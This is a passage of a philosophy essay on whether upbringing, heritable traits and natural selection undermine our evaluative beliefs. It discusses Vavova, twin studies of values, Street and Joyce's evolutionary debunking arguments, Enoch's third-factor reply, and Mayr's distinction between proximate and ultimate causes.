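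Ronald Dworkin thought that Cohen had nothing to worry about. If Cohen has good reasons for accepting the distinction, he still has them after learning about Harvard, and he can consider himself lucky that his education led him to see their force. If he doesn't have good reasons, he should give up the belief anyway. Vavova replies that this would let us ignore evidence we ought not to ignore. If you learn that someone hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it. You should also doubt what you learned from your favourite biology textbook if you find that it is badly out of date. Both discoveries are evidence that your beliefs may be wrong, even though neither is about Maine or biology.

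A second reply is that the same evidence can rationally support more than one view. Philosophers call this permissivism, and it explains why we don't regard half of a divided jury as irrational. If Cohen could reasonably have either accepted or rejected the distinction, it doesn't seem to matter that he would have rejected it at Harvard. Miriam Schoenfield defends a view of this kind and thinks evidence about irrelevant influences is usually harmless in such cases. Vavova points out that permissivists still expect people to meet their own standards. Someone who values consistency may find that bias or wishful thinking has led him to hold inconsistent beliefs. Schoenfield agrees, and thinks Cohen may have discovered this about himself.

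Roger White argues that the disturbing part of Cohen's story is the disagreement. Intelligent people with the same evidence reached the opposite conclusion, and that would be just as disturbing if Cohen knew nothing about the cause. White also considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but any it had would have become sceptics about the distinction. He grants that Cohen should still worry, but thinks the worry is still about disagreement, now with people who might have existed.

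Vavova answers that irrelevant influences can be worrying even if nobody disagrees. If a dictator brainwashed a whole population, or all human beings shared the same bias, their unanimous agreement would not be reassuring. This seems right in general, although White's explanation fits Cohen's own case rather well. Cohen's only evidence that anything was wrong with the teaching at Oxford was that another good university was producing philosophers who thought the opposite.

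Vavova's own view starts from a thought experiment. You watch a short video, then read data about whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly people. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Later, the experimenters tell you that the video contained hidden cues for half of the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling. They cannot tell you which group you were in.

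It would be absurd to reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore lucky enough to be in the group that wasn't primed. But one of the experimenters could reasonably say that she was lucky not to have been primed. Somebody might have primed her too, but she has no evidence of it, while you have evidence that the chance you were primed is one half. If primed participants are like the third row of the table and the others are like the first, your chance of being convinced by a false claim is the average of 0.90 and 0.10, which is 0.50, as in the second row. Your confidence should drop from about 0.90 to about 0.66.

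Vavova draws the Good Independent Reason Principle from this. To the extent that you have "good independent reason to think that you are mistaken" about a claim, you must revise your confidence in it "accordingly—insofar as you can". "Independent" means setting aside the claim itself and your arguments and evidence for it. "Mistaken" covers being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as being wrong. The principle doesn't determine how much to revise, or even in which direction, because that depends on what the influence was. Sometimes a person knows only that something has distorted her judgement, not how to correct for it.

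Vavova contrasts her principle with a stricter one, on which you must lower your confidence unless you have independent reason to think that you are *not* mistaken. White suspected that worries like Cohen's depend on the stricter principle, which he rejected because it leads to general scepticism. Nobody can set aside everything she believes and then show that her mind is reliable. Vavova's principle doesn't require this. If setting a belief aside would leave someone with nothing to reason from, she has no independent evidence of error, so she need not revise it.

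As Cohen tells the story, he does have such evidence. He thought the two universities were equally good before he chose between them, and his years at Oxford did not change his mind. If there is a fact about the distinction, one of the two was misleading its students, and it could easily have been his. Vavova concludes that he must revise his belief. He would not have to if he had reason to think that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed by a teacher's charm, for example because Harvard's W. V. Quine was very charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer was dull. That reason to trust Oxford more would not depend on who was right about the distinction.

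The principle seems right about the puppy. It is harder to accept for Cohen, who has to set aside both his conclusion and the arguments he spent years studying. He is left with the fact that two equally good universities taught opposite views, which suggests he is about as likely to be wrong as right. A philosopher with better arguments would have to give up most of his confidence, just as one with worse arguments would. Vavova would say that neither can tell from his own point of view which one he is.

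For values, the principle separates cases that look alike. The man who grew up in a feud would not hate the children in the next valley if he had grown up there himself. His elders may also have lied to him about who burned down whose barn, and he can check this without first deciding whether the hatred is justified. If they lied, he has good independent reason to distrust what they taught him. The mother might think differently about her daughter if she had grown up in a community that raised its children in common. But that alone should not worry her much unless she has some reason to think that people in such communities judge these matters at least as well as her own neighbours do.

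### Small doubts

Most real cases are less clear than the puppy case, and people often become only slightly less sure of their beliefs. Silva (2016), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that this response shows their justification has weakened. He imagines Reggie, who believes in God partly because of philosophical arguments he has studied carefully. Reggie then notices that such arguments mostly convince people from religious communities like his own, and that he would probably not believe if he had grown up elsewhere. His confidence falls slightly, say from 0.90 to 0.88.

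Silva argues that the discovery must have reduced Reggie's justification, whereas White thinks that facts about upbringing can never weaken a belief's justification by themselves. If White is right, Reggie is still justified in believing to degree 0.90 and in thinking that 0.90 is the right degree. But his small drop in confidence, to 0.88, also seems reasonable, at least in the sense that nobody could blame him. He would then reasonably believe to degree 0.88 while reasonably thinking that he ought to believe to degree 0.90. Silva thinks this combination cannot be reasonable, because it is a kind of hypocrisy that philosophers call akrasia. The same argument works against Schoenfield and others who allow such discoveries to matter only in special circumstances.

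White could reply that Reggie is merely confused. People who make an innocent mistake about what counts as evidence may be blameless for holding two attitudes that don't fit together. Silva thinks his opponents would have to say this about every such case, which he finds implausible, but it is not obvious why they couldn't. Even if the argument succeeds in showing that justification falls, it doesn't show by how much.

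Sometimes the better response is to investigate, rather than abandon the belief or dismiss the challenge to it. Yarandi (2023) calls these situations "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*. In one, Silvia, a historian of medicine, finds documents showing that the Soviet authorities contained an outbreak of plague in the late 1930s. A friend who has not read them says that Silvia trusts them only because she grew up in a communist household. Silvia is not political, and the remark is too weak a reason to abandon her conclusion, but she can't dismiss it entirely.

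Yarandi argues that such a remark gives her a reason to investigate rather than to stop believing. She could try to find out how far her upbringing affects her judgement, perhaps with psychological tests. If that is impossible, she could look for more documents, or show the ones she has to historians with a different background and see whether they reach the same conclusion. With enough further evidence, the original influence stops mattering. Yarandi gives the example of a man who first rejected the idea that the sun goes round the earth because his father believed it and he disliked his father. The son later took a doctorate in astronomy.

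Yarandi also holds that these reasons recommend an inquiry but do not require one. Silvia would do well to check her belief, but it would not be irrational for her to lose interest in the subject and leave it unchecked, although her job as a historian might oblige her to check. This is less plausible for values that affect other people. If the mother suspects that her upbringing has made her care too little about strangers' children, and three thousand pounds would spare one of them a serious illness, losing interest in the question is hardly a good reason not to inquire.

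### Would we value other things if we had grown up elsewhere?

Philosophers usually assume that a different upbringing would have given us different values. Twin studies partly test this assumption. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins resemble each other in a trait more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. They attribute any remaining resemblance to the twins' shared environment, and the differences between twins to experiences they did not share and to measurement error.

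*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites an earlier study in which authoritarianism scores, corrected for measurement error, correlated at 0.88 between identical twins and 0.60 between fraternal twins. In the basic method, doubling the gap gives a genetic share of 0.56. Subtracting this from 0.88 leaves 0.32 for the shared environment, and the remaining 0.12 is individual experience. But people tend to marry others with similar politics, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than the method assumes. When researchers allow for this, they attribute less to the shared environment.

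One recent study concerns a value closely related to the mother's problem. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes work by Timothy Bates on 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. Bates measured "impartial beneficence", a commitment to everyone's well-being without favouring any person or group, and "instrumental harm", a willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Heritability was 58% for impartial beneficence and 42% for instrumental harm. Growing up in the same household made little difference to either.

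Other studies mostly find that genes matter, but their estimates of how much differ. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found statistically significant heritability estimates from 24.5% to 85.7%, with generally weaker effects of the shared family environment. *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, a study of 695 Australian twins, reports estimates from 10.8% for valuing power to 38% for valuing conformity, and finds that environment alone best explains differences in how much people value achievement. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* mentions an earlier test of moral judgements that found little sign of genetic influence.

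Genetic differences seem to influence some values early in life. *Values in Middle Childhood* reports on 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. Genes accounted for 29% of the differences in how much the children valued concern for others over self-interest, 47% in how much they valued their own success and power, and 31% in how much they valued tradition and security. Genes accounted for none of the differences in openness to change, of which the shared environment accounted for 19% and individual experience for 81%.

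The family has more influence on political attitudes. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* attributes 32% of the differences in authoritarianism to genes, 30% to the shared environment and 37% to individual experience. For altruism, the figures are 32%, 8% and 60%. Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 German families with twins, including many parents and other siblings. They found that parents passed on authoritarian attitudes, meaning a preference for order and convention over social change, through both their genes and the home they provided. They found no such effect of parents on how much people want some groups to dominate others. To their surprise, the environment that twins share mattered more for authoritarianism in adults than in fifteen-year-olds. They measured each attitude with only four questions, and the answers were not very consistent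 with one another.

A heritability of 58% for impartiality means that genetic differences account for 58% of the variation in impartiality among the people studied, in the conditions in which they grew up. It does not mean that genes produced 58% of any one person's impartiality. Heritability is undefined for a trait that everyone has to the same degree, even if the trait depends entirely on genes. If all mothers loved their children equally, a twin study could not show why. A value with high heritability can still change. Someone with conservative leanings may choose conservative friends who strengthen those leanings, and a twin study can count this effect of friendship as genetic.

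Nearly all the twins in the Brisbane study grew up in Australia, so the study leaves out differences between countries. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) make this point about single-country studies of happiness in *Worldwide Well-Being*, and the same reasoning applies to values. If two equally large countries each had a variance of 1 in impartiality scores, with 0.58 of it due to genes and none to the household, a study of either country alone would find no effect of the shared environment. But if culture alone made the average score 2 points higher in one country than in the other, combining the two populations would double the variance to 2. Genes would then account for 29% of it and the country for 50%.

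So whether the claim "raised elsewhere, I would value otherwise" is true depends on where "elsewhere" is. If the mother had grown up in another household on the same street, she might well feel much as she does now about strangers' children, though her attitude to authority might be different. Twin studies within one country don't show what she would think if she had grown up on another continent. They also don't contradict Cohen. Siblings usually go to different universities, so a university's effect counts as individual experience, which often accounts for the largest share of the variation.

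It also wouldn't help her to learn that she would have had the same values wherever she had grown up. That would show that her upbringing was not the cause, but genes are also an irrelevant influence in Vavova's sense. An inherited tendency to put her daughter first is no better evidence that she ought to do so than a tendency learned from her parents, unless there is reason to think that genes are more likely to spread if they incline people towards true evaluative beliefs.

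## Values shaped by natural selection

Natural selection favours beliefs that help their owners to leave descendants, and it is an open question whether true beliefs about value do this better than false ones. In a passage that Kahane quotes, Charles Darwin suggested that if humans had evolved to be more like bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. These women would presumably feel as sure of themselves as the mother who puts her daughter first.

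In 2006, the philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce independently developed arguments based on this worry. Street argues against objectivism, the view that some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes toward them, while Joyce challenges the justification of our moral beliefs.

### Street's dilemma

Objectivists, whom Street calls realists, hold that Hitler would have been depraved even if all of us, after any amount of reflection, had come to approve of him. This goes further than saying that people can be wrong about what is valuable. Philosophers who reject objectivism can also say that a man who looks down on foreigners may be wrong by his own standards, if his contempt would not survive careful comparison with the rest of his values.

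Street's argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgements people make.
2. An objectivist must say either that this influence has nothing to do with the truth about value, or that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp that truth.
3. If the influence has nothing to do with the truth, most of our evaluative judgements are probably mistaken, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
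4. Selection did not favour ancestors for grasping truths about value, because a better scientific explanation of our judgements leaves those truths out.
5. So if objectivism is true, most of our evaluative judgements are probably mistaken.

Street finds this result so far-fetched that she rejects objectivism instead.

Her evidence that selection influenced our values is that people in most times and places have thought that they have reason to stay alive, that they should repay kindness with kindness, and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Creatures with the opposite views would run off cliffs and attack their young, and would soon die out. Chimpanzees seem to share some of our tendencies, such as helping other chimpanzees that have groomed them or given them food.

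Selection acted on wordless urges rather than on considered judgements, so Street claims only that our judgements would have been different if those urges had been very different. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the cubs' mothers mate with the males soon afterwards. If we had evolved like lions, we would probably object less to infanticide.

Some of our tendencies may have spread by chance, without doing our ancestors any good. Kahane points out that this wouldn't help an objectivist, since a tendency that spread by chance is even more like a belief formed by tossing a coin.

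Suppose an objectivist says that selection had nothing to do with the truth about value. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. As a rough illustration, imagine twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions about value, with selection settling our answers without regard to the truth. Our chance of getting at least fifteen right would be about 0.02, the same as the chance of at least fifteen heads in twenty coin tosses. The chance would be even lower for real questions about value, because they have many more than two possible answers. These include judgements that nobody makes, such as Street's example that we have a reason to scream at anything purple.

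The objectivist may reply that we can correct for selection's influence, because people have spent thousands of years thinking critically about their values. Street agrees that this thinking has changed our values a great deal. But we can criticise one value only by relying on others, and if selection distorted nearly all of them, the values we relied on were mostly distorted too.

Street therefore thinks an objectivist does better to say that selection favoured our ancestors for seeing the truth. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to her that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, which she calls the adaptive link account. On this account, evaluative judgements link circumstances to useful responses. They do so more flexibly than the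 reflex that jerks a hand back from a hot surface or the mechanism that snaps a Venus flytrap shut on an insect. When a mother hears her daughter cry out, she feels that the cry calls for a response, and she gets up. Ancestors who felt this way looked after their children and so left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct.

Street prefers the adaptive link account partly because it assumes less, since it doesn't refer to truths about value. It is also clearer about how the judgements helped our ancestors. An objective moral truth can't physically harm anyone the way a cliff or a predator can, so it is hard to see what an ancestor gained by noticing it. Finally, the account explains judgements that many of us now reject. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This makes sense if the tendency steered help towards relatives and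 people likely to return it, but an ability to see moral truths would not have produced this tendency.

Selection and many other causes gave us our attitudes. In Street's view, what is valuable depends on which of these attitudes survive scrutiny in light of the rest. If so, it is no coincidence that broken bones are bad and that selection led us to think so. One objection is that if we had evolved like Darwin's bees, and our attitudes had survived our own scrutiny, this view seems to imply that killing our brothers really would have been our duty, whereas objectivists think we would have been wrong to believe that.

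### Joyce's pill

Joyce's argument starts from a thought experiment, quoted in Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. Suppose you believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and then discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that makes people believe that. Joyce thinks you should no longer trust your belief, even though the discovery doesn't show that it's false. He thinks natural selection acted like the pill. On his account, it gave us the ability to make moral judgements because they helped our ancestors to cooperate, and we can explain this without assuming that any moral judgement is true.

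Much of the detail in people's moral beliefs comes from upbringing and circumstances rather than selection. Joyce therefore also imagines a pill that makes people form beliefs about Napoleon, while random features of their surroundings determine which beliefs they form. People who discovered that they had taken this pill would have no more reason to trust their beliefs about Napoleon.

Joyce and Street start from similar premises but reach different conclusions. Joyce thinks moral language is objectivist, because to call an act wrong is to claim that it is wrong whatever anyone feels about it. He therefore accepts that our moral beliefs are unjustified. But he doesn't think all evaluative language works this way, so people can still have reasons that depend on their own desires, which may include reasons to keep talking about right and wrong as a useful fiction. He could tell the mother that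 she has no justification for believing she has a duty to her daughter, but that she still has reason to look after her because she loves her.

Kahane explains that Street, by contrast, treats objectivism as an evaluative claim that we should give up if it fits badly with everything else we value. Kahane also describes a bleaker possibility than either of them accepts. If objectivism is part of the meaning of all evaluative language, and the evolutionary argument works, we could not justifiably believe that we have reason to do anything, including keeping up a useful fiction.

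The Napoleon example differs from morality in that someone who doubts what the pill made him believe can look up the battle in a library. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2021) offers a closer comparison. Explorers from Earth find a planet whose inhabitants are very like us, except that they never enter certain forests. They say the forests are forbidden but can't give any further reason. Some of their philosophers think they should minimise the total time anyone spends there, while others think each person has a duty to stay out, which other duties can outweigh. The explorers then work out that the forests once held radioactive thorium, which has since decayed into lead. The radiation caused mutations in eggs and sperm, so selection favoured individuals who felt they ought to keep away.

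Koon argues that once the inhabitants learn this, they are less justified in believing that the forests are objectively forbidden. This seems right, and it shows that evolutionary history can at least sometimes undermine an evaluative belief. However, the ban is unusual because it is unconnected to anything else the inhabitants care about. The mother can give further reasons for her partiality, and a debunker would have to explain those away too.

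Joyce's later paper *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals* (2013) includes a more cautious version of the debunking argument, which he describes as the most promising one. It tries to shift the burden of proof onto people who think their moral beliefs are justified. His recent book, *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, argues that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify moral beliefs. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, replies that Joyce's reasons for calling them unreliable do not withstand scrutiny.

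### Why eyesight seems to escape

Street argues that the same reasoning doesn't undermine our trust in what we see and hear, even though selection also shaped our eyes and ears. We can't explain why it helped our ancestors to notice predators without saying that there were predators, which ate those who failed to notice. This argument doesn't assume that truth is always useful. Most animals, for example, would gain nothing by detecting the lowest-frequency radio waves, and would waste energy on the organs needed to do so. Koon adds that an accurate picture of food, mates and hazards is normally a great advantage, although selection has not made our vision perfect and may occasionally favour an illusion.

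The mother uses both kinds of ability when her daughter cries out. Her hearing has to detect real cries. If it were wrong half the time, she would often sit still while her daughter was in danger. Her feeling that the cry calls for a response only has to get her out of her chair. Even if it were objectively false that parents ought to respond to their children's cries, her hearing would work as before, she would still get up, and the genes behind the feeling would spread just as well.

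Some objectivists, whom Street calls value naturalists, argue that our ancestors could have evolved to notice values just as they evolved to notice predators. They think goodness is a natural property, much as water is H2O. If moral facts were facts about what helps people to cooperate, for instance, our ancestors would have had obvious reasons to notice them. Street asks how anyone knows that goodness is this natural property rather than another. Naturalists such as Nicholas Sturgeon work this out from the moral judgements that seem most secure, such as the judgement that Hitler was depraved. But if selection distorted our moral judgements, any conclusion we draw from them about which property goodness is will be distorted too.

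Both sides still have defenders. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that all three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson also answers Street's criticism of naturalists like Sturgeon, and holds that we know many mind-independent truths about what we ought to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, objects that even if Williamson is right, knowing such a truth does not settle what to do. The mother might learn that she ought to send the money to the sick child and still have to decide whether to send it. If so, refuting Street would give objectivists less than they hoped for.

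### What an explanation can leave out

Street and Joyce both rely on the point that we can explain evaluative judgements without assuming that they are true. Sinclair argues that this is not enough to undermine those judgements. Suppose Jo believes that the water in her pipes has frozen. We can explain her belief by saying that the H2O in the pipes has frozen, without using the word "water", and her belief is no less justified. We are also justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise can't cause that belief today.

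In Sinclair's moral example, a man called Jones tortures someone. I judge that this is wrong, partly because evolution gave me a capacity for moral judgement and partly because I can see that the torture causes agony that the victim doesn't want. This explanation includes the agony but not the wrongness. Even so, if the agony makes the act wrong, my judgement is sensitive to the truth. If Jones had done nothing wrong, there would have been no agony, and I would not have condemned him.

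The obvious objection is that this assumes causing agony is wrong. Sinclair replies that it would be unfair to assume a moral truth to explain why people believe it, but that the assumption has a different purpose here. The debunker claims that if we can explain a judgement without mentioning its truth, the judgement is not sensitive to the truth. To show that this doesn't follow, we only need a possible case in which a judgement can be explained that way and is still sensitive to the truth.

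### The third-factor reply

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, builds a full reply to Street along similar lines. He thinks that the strongest challenge to objectivists is to explain why our evaluative beliefs correlate with the truth about value. When two things correlate, usually one causes the other or something else explains both. Barometers fall before storms because low air pressure affects the barometer and also brings the storm. Enoch's kind of objectivist cannot say that truths about value cause our beliefs, since he thinks such truths cause nothing, or that our beliefs make the truths true. So he looks for a third factor, like the air pressure, and proposes survival:

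1. Survival, or reproductive success, is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favours creatures that do what helps them to survive and reproduce.
3. Creatures tend to do what they believe is good, so selection favours those who believe that what helps them to survive and reproduce is good.
4. So selection has pushed our evaluative beliefs towards the truth, even though their truth did not cause them.

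If Enoch is right, Street's second step leaves out the possibility that selection's influence is related to truths about value even though selection didn't favour our ancestors for grasping them. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony. The philosopher Leibniz used that phrase for things that match without affecting each other because God arranged them that way, but Enoch's harmony doesn't need God.

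The reply greatly reduces the luck we need. When we treated the twenty questions about value as unrelated, the chance of getting at least fifteen right was about 0.02. But if all our answers follow from the assumption that survival is good, we only have to be lucky about that assumption, and the chance on the same coin-tossing model rises to one half. Enoch also thinks the correlation is modest, since people are often wrong about value. He therefore only needs selection to have given us a roughly correct starting point that reasoning could improve, even if survival isn't the highest good or good in every case.

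Critics say that the reply begs the question, because the belief that survival is good is itself evaluative, and selection would have given it to us whether or not it was true. A man who has taken Joyce's pill could similarly argue that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, that the pill makes people believe this, and that the pill therefore leads people to the truth. Koon thinks that any evolutionary debunking argument will probably struggle against third-factor replies unless it requires independent evidence. This means that someone with reason to doubt a faculty must judge its reliability without relying on the beliefs it produces.

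Objectivists answer that we can't meet this requirement for our senses either. We know from fossils and from watching living animals that our ancestors had predators, and we use our eyes to study both. If we can use sight to explain why sight is reliable, objectivists ask, why can't we use our values to explain why they are reliable? Vavova adds that a debunker who sets every value aside will have no way to argue that our values are mistaken.

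This answer has some force, but the two cases differ. When people used their eyes to investigate their eyes, they discovered blind spots and optical illusions, and they might have discovered something much worse. The third-factor reply could hardly fail. Darwin's bees could say that the good of the hive is good, that selection favours bees who believe this, and that their beliefs are therefore broadly true. Since every species could defend its values this way, the argument cannot establish that any species' values are correct. It does show that an objectivist who is entitled to his values need not see their truth as an amazing coincidence, but it will do little to reassure someone who has already begun to doubt his values.

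The reply also does not justify the mother's partiality towards her daughter. If survival is good, she is right to care whether her daughter lives, but the sick child's survival is good too, and her daughter would survive with crooked teeth. To defend her partiality, an objectivist would have to assume something stronger, such as that it is good for parents to favour their own children, which is the belief in dispute.

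Pain looks like a safer starting point than survival, since hardly anyone doubts that it is bad for the person who feels it. Street argues that objectivists must choose between two definitions of pain. If pain is a sensation that someone might enjoy, it is no longer obviously bad. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to like the feeling. He has plenty of reasons to let the leg heal, but the feeling doesn't seem to be one of them. If pain is by definition a sensation that we feel some urge to stop, its badness depends partly on our attitude to it, and objectivism is wrong about pain. An objectivist might accept that a raw dislike helps to make pain bad, but insist that our considered judgements about pain do not. This is a weaker objectivism than the one Street attacks, but it may be all that some objectivists want.

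### Reason as a by-product

Natural selection gave us general abilities rather than a specific skill at astrophysics, yet we can use them to do astrophysics and trust the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes a similar possibility for morality. Even if an evolved tendency to favour relatives explains our belief in special duties to family, we may believe in equal human dignity because we have thought about it and grasped that it is true.

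Street replies that an ability to detect objective truths about value would have to be complex and specialised, and that such abilities don't appear by accident. Nobody thinks the human eye, for example, is a side effect of selection for something else. If the ability grew out of a simpler ability to grasp truths about value, we still have to explain where the simpler one came from.

The reply is strong if grasping a moral truth is like seeing, but weaker if grasping one mostly involves abilities that are useful for many purposes, such as noticing inconsistencies and imagining other people's lives. Those abilities still need evaluative premises to work on, though, and the objectivist has to explain why we should trust those premises. Kahane thinks Street and Joyce's causal explanation is also incomplete. Values differ greatly between cultures and periods, so evolution very probably doesn't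 directly explain all of them. If it explains only some, and we can roughly tell which, we should lower our confidence in those values in proportion to its influence on them.

### Why debunking spreads

Joshua Greene and Peter Singer use evolution to challenge a much narrower set of moral judgements. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many people think it is acceptable to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead, but wrong to stop it by pushing somebody in front of it. Philosophers call the second judgement deontological because it implies that some acts are wrong even when they would save more lives. Greene suggests that we make this judgement because our ancestors lived with hand-to-hand violence for a very long time and evolved a strong aversion to it, whereas indirect ways of killing are too recent to provoke the same response. Singer asks why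 it should matter morally whether a way of killing people existed a million years ago. Both conclude that such intuitions are no objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

Kahane makes two objections to arguments like this. The first is that they presuppose objectivism, the view that there are truths about value independent of our attitudes. If there are no such truths, it makes no sense to complain that evolution fails to track them. Bernard Williams rejected both utilitarianism and objectivism, so Greene and Singer have given him no reason to change his mind. Kahane points out that, oddly, a person who became an objectivist might for that reason alone have to replace an ethics of duties with a utilitarian one.

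Some philosophers think that debunking arguments don't have to assume objectivism. Sinclair assumes only that moral judgements are the sort of thing that can be justified, which many opponents of objectivism accept. Joyce argues that a debunking strategy can work even if moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs, as noncognitivists hold. Kahane's point still seems right about arguments that evolution failed to track an independent truth, and Greene and Singer's argument is most naturally read as one of these.

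Kahane's other objection is that evolutionary debunking is hard to limit to selected values. Greene also suggests that distant children in need fail to move us only because our ancestors could never meet or help people so far away, and he doubts that we can admit this and still feel justified in ignoring them. This is uncomfortable for the mother, who is about to spend the price of a sick child's treatment on a brace. But Kahane notes that evolution also explains why we care about helping anyone. An egoist could ask with equal force why he should make sacrifices for others merely because an accident of evolution made him sensitive to their suffering. Egoism is open to the same challenge, because evolution obviously explains why animals care especially about themselves.

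Singer thinks evolution doesn't discredit impartial altruism. Selection can explain why we help relatives and people who may return the favour, but concern for everyone equally would not have helped our ancestors, so he thinks we must have arrived at it by reasoning. Kahane replies by imagining a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own garden. Someone tells him that his garden isn't special, so if he is going to count grass, he should count all the grass in the world. The reasoning is correct, but if counting the grass in one garden is pointless, so is counting the rest. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for our own families, we can't rescue that concern by extending it to everyone.

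Bates's twin study of impartiality is another small difficulty for Singer, because it suggests that people's commitment to impartiality depends on more than reasoning. The study doesn't show that selection favoured impartiality.

Utilitarians also need to know what well-being is, and the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad are among the easiest to explain by selection. Kahane suspects that if we removed every evaluative belief that evolution had influenced, anything left would be far stranger than utilitarianism, and closer to Nietzsche than to Singer. A critic who uses evolution against the mother's partiality probably thinks she should help the sick child because illness is bad and children's lives matter. His argument would count against those beliefs too, since evolution explains them at least as easily as it explains her partiality.

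Greene and Singer could reply that they object to the trolley intuition because it depends on something morally irrelevant, whether you kill with your hands or by pulling a switch. That may be a good objection, but it relies on a moral judgement about what is relevant. Someone who thinks it is worse to kill with your own hands will not accept the objection, whatever they learn about evolution.

### The whale's tail

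In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen (2014) agrees that evolution can debunk moral beliefs but thinks most debunkers have misunderstood why. They usually argue that selection favoured our moral tendencies for their useful effects, whether or not the resulting beliefs were true. Mogensen thinks this type of argument fails because selection is only part of the full explanation of a belief, which also includes causes within the believer's own life. Even if truth plays no part in the evolutionary explanation, it may play a part in the rest.

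Mogensen's own argument relies on accidents of ancestry, which are common in biology. Whales, for example, have horizontal tail fins, while fish have vertical ones. Selection explains why whales' tails are good for swimming, but a horizontal tail has no special advantage where whales live. Whales have horizontal tails because they descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down. Selection adapted that movement for swimming, and a tail that beats up and down has to be horizontal. If their ancestors' spines had bent from side to side, whales would probably have vertical tails and swim equally well.

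Mogensen thinks that parts of our moral outlook reflect our ancestry in a similarly arbitrary way, and that this undermines them. He connects the problem to disagreement. Creatures as intelligent and well informed as we are might have had different moral intuitions only because they had different ancestors. This resembles Cohen's worry about Oxford and Harvard, except that the creatures who disagree with us are imaginary.

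The argument from ancestry is more selective than Street's or Joyce's, because many lineages might arrive at the same value. Any large animal that swims fast needs some way of pushing against the water, such as a tail. Likewise, any species whose young are helpless for years needs adults who will look after them, so the mother's pull towards her daughter may be like having a tail. But her belief about how far parents may favour their children when a stranger's child is seriously ill could be more like the direction in which the tail moves. It may depend on details of how our ancestors lived, such as how many young they had and whether other group members helped to raise them.

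The reliability of the imaginary creatures also affects whether she should lose confidence in that belief. Vavova's principle requires good independent reason to think that one is mistaken, and a possible disagreement is weak evidence of that. Cohen at least knew that Harvard was a good university, but nobody knows how good Darwin's bees would be at ethics, and it is hard to see how we could find out without using our own values to assess theirs.

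## How far back to look: near and remote causes

When her daughter cries out, a mother gets up because she hears the cry, and also because ancestors who ignored such cries left fewer descendants. The first is a near cause, which biologists call "proximate". Near causes operate within a person's own life, and include learning and brain mechanisms. The second is a remote cause, which biologists call "ultimate". Remote causes, such as natural selection, operate over the history of the lineage. If a belief's history can count against it, we need to know which kind of cause to look at.

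### The warbler and the mother

The biologist Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers. Warblers eat insects, so the bird would have starved if it had stayed for the winter. It had inherited a tendency to migrate in response to certain signals, unlike the screech owl nesting beside it, which stays all year. The shortening days had made its body ready to migrate. And a mass of cold air had arrived that day. Mayr called the first two causes ultimate and the last two proximate.

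We can give the same four answers for the mother. Human babies die if nobody looks after them. She has inherited a tendency to respond to children in distress. Years of caring for her daughter have made her quick to notice her daughter's voice, and her daughter has just cried out. The mother's own childhood is also a near cause, although it ended decades ago. Culture is harder to place, because her parents taught her its customs within her lifetime, but they are much older than she is.

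Mayr thought that biologists had wasted a lot of time arguing when one side meant near causes and the other meant remote ones. Earlier writers had said that tadpoles grow legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that even the youngest tadpole, which could not live on land, will grow legs if someone feeds it thyroid gland. Both explanations are right, just as the mother can get up because she loves her daughter and also because of kin selection.

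The biologists' terms are confusing because, as Haig (2013) points out in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, they have come to cover two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between a trait's mechanism and its adaptive function. Mayr mostly meant the first, but many biologists now mean the second, and Haig recommends giving up "ultimate cause" altogether. A trait can have a historical cause without being adaptive, as with the whale's horizontal tail, which has no advantage over a vertical one. "Near" and "remote" refer only to the distinction between immediate and historical causes.

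### What selection leaves open

Mogensen objects to most debunkers that selection is only part of what explains a belief. His objection depends on the distinction between near and remote causes. In his thesis and a 2015 paper, he calls it a fallacy to conclude that because a remote cause was insensitive to the truth, the near process by which each of us forms moral beliefs is insensitive to it too.

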